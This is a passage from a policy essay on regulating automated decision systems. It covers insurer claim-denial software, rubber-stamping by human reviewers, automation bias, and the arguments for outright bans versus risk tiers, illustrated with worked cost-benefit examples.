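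Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, and said the system sped up payment for routine tests. The program used a simple matching rule rather than AI, and it handled bills for care that patients had already received. Every denial had a doctor's name on it, so a law that required only a human signature would have changed nothing. SB 1120 also requires considering the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds.

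Reviewers may also follow the software because their employer wants them to. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in the health news outlet STAT that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used an algorithm to predict how long elderly patients would need rehabilitation. Managers set staff a target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction. Such a target gives staff a strong reason not to disagree with the algorithm, even though they have the power to. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides carers and does not decide coverage.

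Doctors who are free to disagree with software often go along with it too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, they did so about 20% of the time, and very experienced radiologists did so about 45% of the time. Reviewing claims is a different task, but an insurer's doctor usually has less time and never meets the patient.

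The easiest way for a regulator to check for rubber-stamping is to ask the insurer how long each reviewer spent on each denial, which its software probably records already. Very short times are good evidence of rubber-stamping, but long times prove little, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

The share of recommendations that reviewers reject is harder to interpret. Suppose software recommends 1,000 denials, of which 100 are wrong, and reviewers correctly reverse 20. The regulator sees a reversal rate of 2%, but it would see the same rate if the software had made only 20 mistakes and the reviewers had caught them all. To tell these cases apart, it needs independent doctors to examine a random sample of the 980 remaining denials. In a sample of 200, they should find about 16 mistakes in the first case and none in the second. The regulator could also plant fictitious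 requests that any competent doctor would approve and count how many the reviewers deny.

Data on appeals are easier to get but biased. In 2023, only 12% of denials in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose, led to an appeal, according to the health research group KFF. Insurers at least partly reversed 82% of those, or nearly one in ten of all denials. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 82% rate can't be applied to denials that weren't appealed.

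State regulators could not run these checks on every insurer. Federal law largely keeps them from regulating coverage decisions in Medicare Advantage, the market in which UnitedHealth used its prediction tool. It also shields employers that pay for their staff's care directly, and most Americans with insurance through work are in such plans. Even a strict reading of SB 1120 would leave many patients' reviews up to their insurers.

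## The arguments for bans and for risk tiers, tested

When an insurer's doctors approve a program's refusals within seconds, a government can ban the program or enforce proper review. Scholars and campaigners were arguing over that choice before most AI laws existed. They disagree partly about facts, such as how often an assessor would catch a harmful tool, and partly about values, such as whether it can be wrong to use a tool even if it is accurate.

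### The case for bans

The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of big technology companies, argues in *Bright-Line Rules that Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale* that governments should ban AI outright for emotion detection, social scoring, predictive policing and the denial of health insurance claims. A bright-line rule leaves nothing to weigh case by case, and the institute thinks such rules make clear that the public decides where companies may use AI. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, the institute's joint framework with the campaign groups Accountable Tech and EPIC, also supports such rules because companies tend to favour regulation that is slow, hard to enforce and reliant on people who have already suffered harm to hold them to account.

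Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue in *Artificial Power* that AI on its present course weakens the public's position "whether or not the technology even works well". They think it is a mistake to judge systems one at a time, because powerful organisations often use AI on people who cannot opt out or appeal.

An argument this broad has no obvious limit. The institute's list also forbids military AI and AI that helps to extract oil, gas or coal. Those bans mainly reflect objections to war and fossil fuels. Read literally, a ban on "military applications" would also cover software that schedules repairs to army lorries.

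Kaminski's more precise objection is that risk regulation adds up harm across a whole population, so a terrible harm to a few people can be outweighed by a modest benefit to many. It also lets experts make political choices that look technical. American regulators used a conversion factor of 100 to judge from animal studies how much of a carcinogen in food was safe for people. The number looked scientific, but Kaminski calls it a policy decision. Under the AI Act, private standards bodies will make similar choices, such as how unequal a hiring program's results may be.

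Kaminski also criticises the EU's tiers for "cliff effects", in which a small difference between two systems leads to very different duties. But these effects are strongest with bans. An EU employer may legally score a transcript of its agents' calls but not the sound of their voices.

### Deciding about people by predicting their future

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues object to programs that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future so that someone can make a decision about that person, such as a court's risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Their objection doesn't cover a program that applies written welfare rules, because it makes no prediction.

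They find seven flaws in these tools:

- A good prediction may not show what to do. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing could help them get there instead of jailing them.
- Developers often predict a stand-in for what matters. Optum's ImpactPro predicted patients' healthcare costs when the aim was to find out who needed care.
- The data may come from somewhere else. In some places that used one pre-trial tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so courts there detained too many people.
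- Much of what happens in people's lives is hard to predict by any method.
- When two groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, no program can be fair to both by every definition.
- Proper appeals use up much of the time that the tool was meant to save.
- People learn to game the score, for example by filling a CV with keywords from the job advert.

Wang and colleagues checked eight prominent tools, including HireVue, and found some evidence of all seven flaws in every one. The evidence is uneven, and for Velogica, which scores life insurance applicants, it is partial or indirect for all seven. The researchers say gaps in the evidence often reflect companies' secrecy or a lack of research.

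Supporters of prediction reply that human judgment is also biased and inconsistent, which Wang and colleagues accept. The economist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue that some policy problems need only a good prediction, just as deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast. Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which does little for a patient who dies soon afterwards. By their figures, moving operations away from the tenth of patients most likely to die soon would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone 38,533 for people who would have survived. About 79% of the refusals would therefore be mistakes, though the operations would go to other patients who would benefit.

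Wang and colleagues want people to treat such tools as illegitimate by default, but not to ban them. A developer could overcome that presumption by showing how it avoids the flaws. The researchers would demand more justification when the stakes are high, the person has little choice or the decision imposes a burden such as jail. They would demand little from a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday.

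They also suggest what to use instead, which few of the earlier bans did. One option is a partial lottery. If 80 of 200 applicants meet a minimum standard and there are 20 interviews, each of the 80 gets a one-in-four chance. Another is a simple public category, such as the age bands used to decide who got Covid vaccines early. A law that names the replacement gives employers less room to choose a worse one, but they would probably resist a lottery.

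### The case for tiers

The main argument for tiers is that duties should be proportional to the danger. Whittlestone and Clarke (2022), in *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics*, describe AI that finds breast cancer in scans, AI that forecasts demand for electricity, and an Amazon tool that marked down women's CVs. They note that most people would presumably give up some privacy for life-saving treatment, and that groups will disagree about how much. A ban settles such trade-offs once, whereas tiers let regulators allow more as a tool improves.

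In *Beyond the False Dichotomy*, Herbosch criticises both the AI Act and a proposed ten-year US moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. Herbosch argues that sweeping rules cover too much or too little, and that having no rules leaves victims unprotected. The paper instead proposes a few narrow duties, such as keeping good records and making clear who is responsible, to support existing liability and discrimination law. These duties could help a rejected applicant a great deal at little cost, because it is hard to sue without knowing how a program works. But New York City's bias audit requirement was also a narrow documentation duty, and hardly any employers published an audit.

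Defining a ban is also difficult when one model has many uses. Wang and Barocas (2025), in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, note that the same model can write children's stories and help to choose tenants. They recommend regulating uses and their effects rather than the model. That advice applies equally to bans and tiers, but a misplaced line does more harm under a ban, because it can make a harmless use illegal.

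### When a rule is cheaper than a judgment

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analysed the economics of a related choice, between rules and standards. Lawmakers decide what a rule, such as a speed limit, requires before anyone acts, while a judge decides what a standard, such as "drive reasonably", requires afterwards, when applying it to what somebody did. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily work out what it requires.

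The number of cases therefore matters. A rule is cheaper overall when

*number of cases > extra cost of writing the rule ÷ extra cost of applying the standard to each case*

Suppose a rule costs 300 units more to write than a standard, and the standard costs 0.5 units more each time someone applies it. The rule is cheaper overall above 600 cases. With 1,000 similar cases it saves 200 units, but with 100 it costs 250 more.

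This seems to favour bans for common uses such as CV screening, but a ban is not always a rule. The EU's ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people depends partly on whether safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", which is a standard. A risk tier could also contain a rule, such as a requirement that a program shortlist women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. Kaplow treats how simple a law is as separate from when its content is decided. The analysis therefore supports clear requirements for frequent, similar uses, but leaves open whether those requirements should be bans.

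### A ban against an assessor

The invented honesty tool from the opening section can show what an assessor has to achieve. Of its 1,000 uses a year, 300 do 10 units of harm each, and the other 700 are harmless and bring 2 units of benefit each. Suppose an assessor checks every use in advance and passes 90% of the harmless ones, and each check takes 0.5 units off the net benefit. The table compares each option with a world where nobody uses the tool, so a ban scores zero if people don't switch to a substitute.

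| Option | Benefit | Harm | Cost of checks | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1,400 | 3,000 | 0 | −1,600 |
| Ban, nobody substitutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assessor passes 20% of harmful uses | 1,260 | 600 | 500 | +160 |
| Assessor passes 50% of harmful uses | 1,260 | 1,500 | 500 | −740 |

The assessor does better than the ban only if it passes fewer than about 25% of the harmful uses, since (1,260 − 500) / 3,000 is 0.253. If it passes only 60% of the harmless uses, the limit falls to about 11%.

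An assessor turns away fewer employers than a ban does, but they are mostly the harmful ones, and they can look for substitutes too. Suppose 60% of those who lose the tool switch to a substitute with half the harm and half the benefit. The ban then scores −480 and the better of the two assessors −518. Tiering has an advantage here only if the assessor also checks the substitute.

The calculation also assumes that an assessor can separate good uses from bad ones, which is possible if some tools are much better than others. If every tool harms people in 30% of its uses, approving any of them does more harm than good, and the checks only add expense. Assessment would then help only if it made developers repair their tools or made users catch individual mistakes.

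### How well do real assessors do?

Nobody can measure how well the EU's high-risk tier works until its duties start in December 2027. Evidence from elsewhere is indirect and mostly discouraging. New York City's enforcement agency missed more than nine in ten of the potential violations that state auditors found, although faults in published audits are easier to spot than a harmful tool. The evidence on human oversight is not much better, since even very experienced radiologists usually gave the wrong rating when a supposed AI suggested it.

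Developers can be too optimistic when they assess their own tools. In 2017 the healthcare software company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool's score is the chance that it ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic claimed a score of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of hospitals used the tool before a 2021 study measured 0.63, according to Wang and colleagues. Epic later stopped selling that version.

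Tests of chatbots have a different weakness, which is that small changes to the questions can change the score. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave 11 language models 160 dangerous requests, each in 20 versions that differed only in details such as wording and capital letters. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5% between versions, and for one it varied by 20%. If a law required a score of 85%, a model that ranged from 75% to 95% could pass or fail depending on how the assessor phrased the questions. The models were fairly small and are now old, so the best current ones may score more consistently. Stanovsky and colleagues also describe a problem that applies to newer models. Engineers understand crashes well enough to predict that a car that protects its passengers at 100 km/h will probably protect them at 50, but no similar theory predicts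 what a language model will do in a new situation.

A program built for one task is easier to assess. Wang and Barocas explain that a credit-scoring model has a clear target, a limited range of inputs and results that another tester can reproduce. Barocas also co-wrote the paper on the seven flaws, and a program can pass such a test and still have several of them. A good result therefore shows that the program predicts well, but not that anyone should act on its predictions.

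These figures suggest that 20% is an ambitious target, at least for an agency with few staff or a company that checks its own work, though none of them measures how often harmful uses pass.

### Ban a tool that does not work, or test it?

If a tool is useless, the 700 harmless uses in the example bring no benefit, so even a perfect assessor would score −500, the cost of the checks, against zero for a ban. But someone first has to find out that the tool is useless. Congress's research office reviewed the evidence on the polygraph five years before the ban, which was sensible. One good review of a whole type of tool costs far less than checking each product or use.

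It also depends on whether anyone can learn the right answer. A hospital finds out within days whether a patient developed sepsis, so it can spot a bad predictor. An employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed, unless it hires regardless of the score, as a few employers did when they tried out honesty tests. Outcomes can also mislead when they reflect existing care. Wang and colleagues describe a program that learned that patients with asthma were less likely to return to hospital. The reason was that doctors had been sending them to intensive care, where they got better treatment.

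The argument for testing is therefore strong for sepsis software and weak for software that reads emotions, because the only check on what someone felt is usually their own account. Governments that skip both steps can do great damage. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud was wrong in 85% of the cases it flagged, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *SOURCE CODE*.

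### Uses that are wrong even when accurate

Some objections would apply even if a test were perfectly accurate. The Federation of American Scientists notes that software that manages workers can increase surveillance and make their hours less predictable even when it is accurate. The EU's top court took a similar view of insurance when it struck down pricing by sex without disputing the statistics.

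Even a small harm of this kind can change the result. Suppose that being scored by the honesty tool is a slight insult to everyone, whatever the score. The assessor that produced the gain of 160 units allows 690 uses, so an insult worth just 0.23 units per use, less than an eighth of the benefit of one harmless use, would cancel that gain. No accuracy test would detect the insult, and a regulator who left it out would approve the tool.

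Giving the insult a number is the kind of political choice Kaminski warns about, and leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. The EU presents its Act as a protector of fundamental rights, but Mei and Sag (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that in practice it uses rights as tools for managing risk and balancing interests. Their description fits the high-risk tier better than the bans, though even the bans have exceptions for purposes such as policing and medicine.

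Supporters of tiers can fairly ask what would replace an insulting practice if it were banned. A ban on scoring by software does not help much if a suspicious manager asks the same questions instead. The case for a ban is stronger when software does something people could not do by hand, such as following everyone who walks through a city.

### Who has to prove what

At present, critics usually have to show that a tool is harmful. Wang and colleagues and the AI Now Institute want developers to show that it is not. Who has the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose there is good evidence that 20 of 100 tools are safe and 10 are harmful, and nobody knows about the other 70. Then 90 tools stay on the market if critics have the burden of proof, but only 20 do if developers have it.

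Which mistake is worse depends on the stakes. An untested kind of use does more harm than good when

*share of harmful uses > benefit of a harmless use ÷ (benefit of a harmless use + harm of a harmful use)*

For the honesty tool, this gives the opening section's figure of one use in six. For a holiday advert that wastes one unit of attention when it is wrong, it gives 2 / (2 + 1), or two in three. This supports putting a heavier burden on the developer of a tool that can lead to someone losing a job or their freedom, and a light one on the travel agency.

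Putting the burden of proof on developers delays some useful products and keeps others off the market, and the people who would have benefited rarely know it. Large companies can also afford proof more easily than small ones. But developers have the data, the code and the money from sales, while a rejected applicant has only the rejection letter.

### Designs between a ban and a tier

A government can forbid a use until somebody proves it safe. Kaminski points out that the United States regulates medicines and nuclear reactors this way, although people often think of the country as hostile to precaution. PYMNTS's *AI Policy Group Says Promising Self-Regulation Is Same Thing as No Regulation* reports that the campaign groups' framework proposes regulating large AI models and automated decisions along the lines of the drug industry. Therapy chatbots would suit this approach, since researchers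 have already run a randomised trial of one.

Drug-style approval suits other software less well. A company may change its model every month, whereas an approved pill stays the same, and Wang and Barocas stress that prompts and later training can alter how a model behaves. Regulators would have to decide which changes need a new trial. Approval also cannot stop uses that are wrong even when the system is accurate, because a perfect lie detector would pass. The EU's high-risk tier already resembles drug approval in requiring an assessment before sale, but most companies will assess their own systems, which no drug regulator would accept as proof.

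A ban can also have an expiry date. Virginia and New Orleans had to pass new laws to undo their facial recognition bans, whereas a ban with an expiry date lapses unless legislators vote to renew it. That gives them a reason to reconsider the ban when a tool has improved. Australia's compulsory review of its genetic testing ban after five years is a milder version. But legislators may know no more about the tool when the ban expires than when it began, unless the ban exempts supervised research, as the Illinois bill on AI therapy would. The ban can also expire at a bad time, such as during a rise in killings.

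Licensing limits who may use a tool instead of forbidding it to everyone. Some American states license polygraph examiners, and Illinois lets only licensed therapists use AI in their work with patients. A regulator with a list of licence holders can treat any use by someone else as a violation, without judging the tool. New York City has no such list of employers that use hiring software. Licence holders also could lose their licence for misusing the tool. But existing professionals gain from keeping newcomers out, and a licence does not guarantee care, since the Cigna doctors who denied claims within seconds were all licensed.
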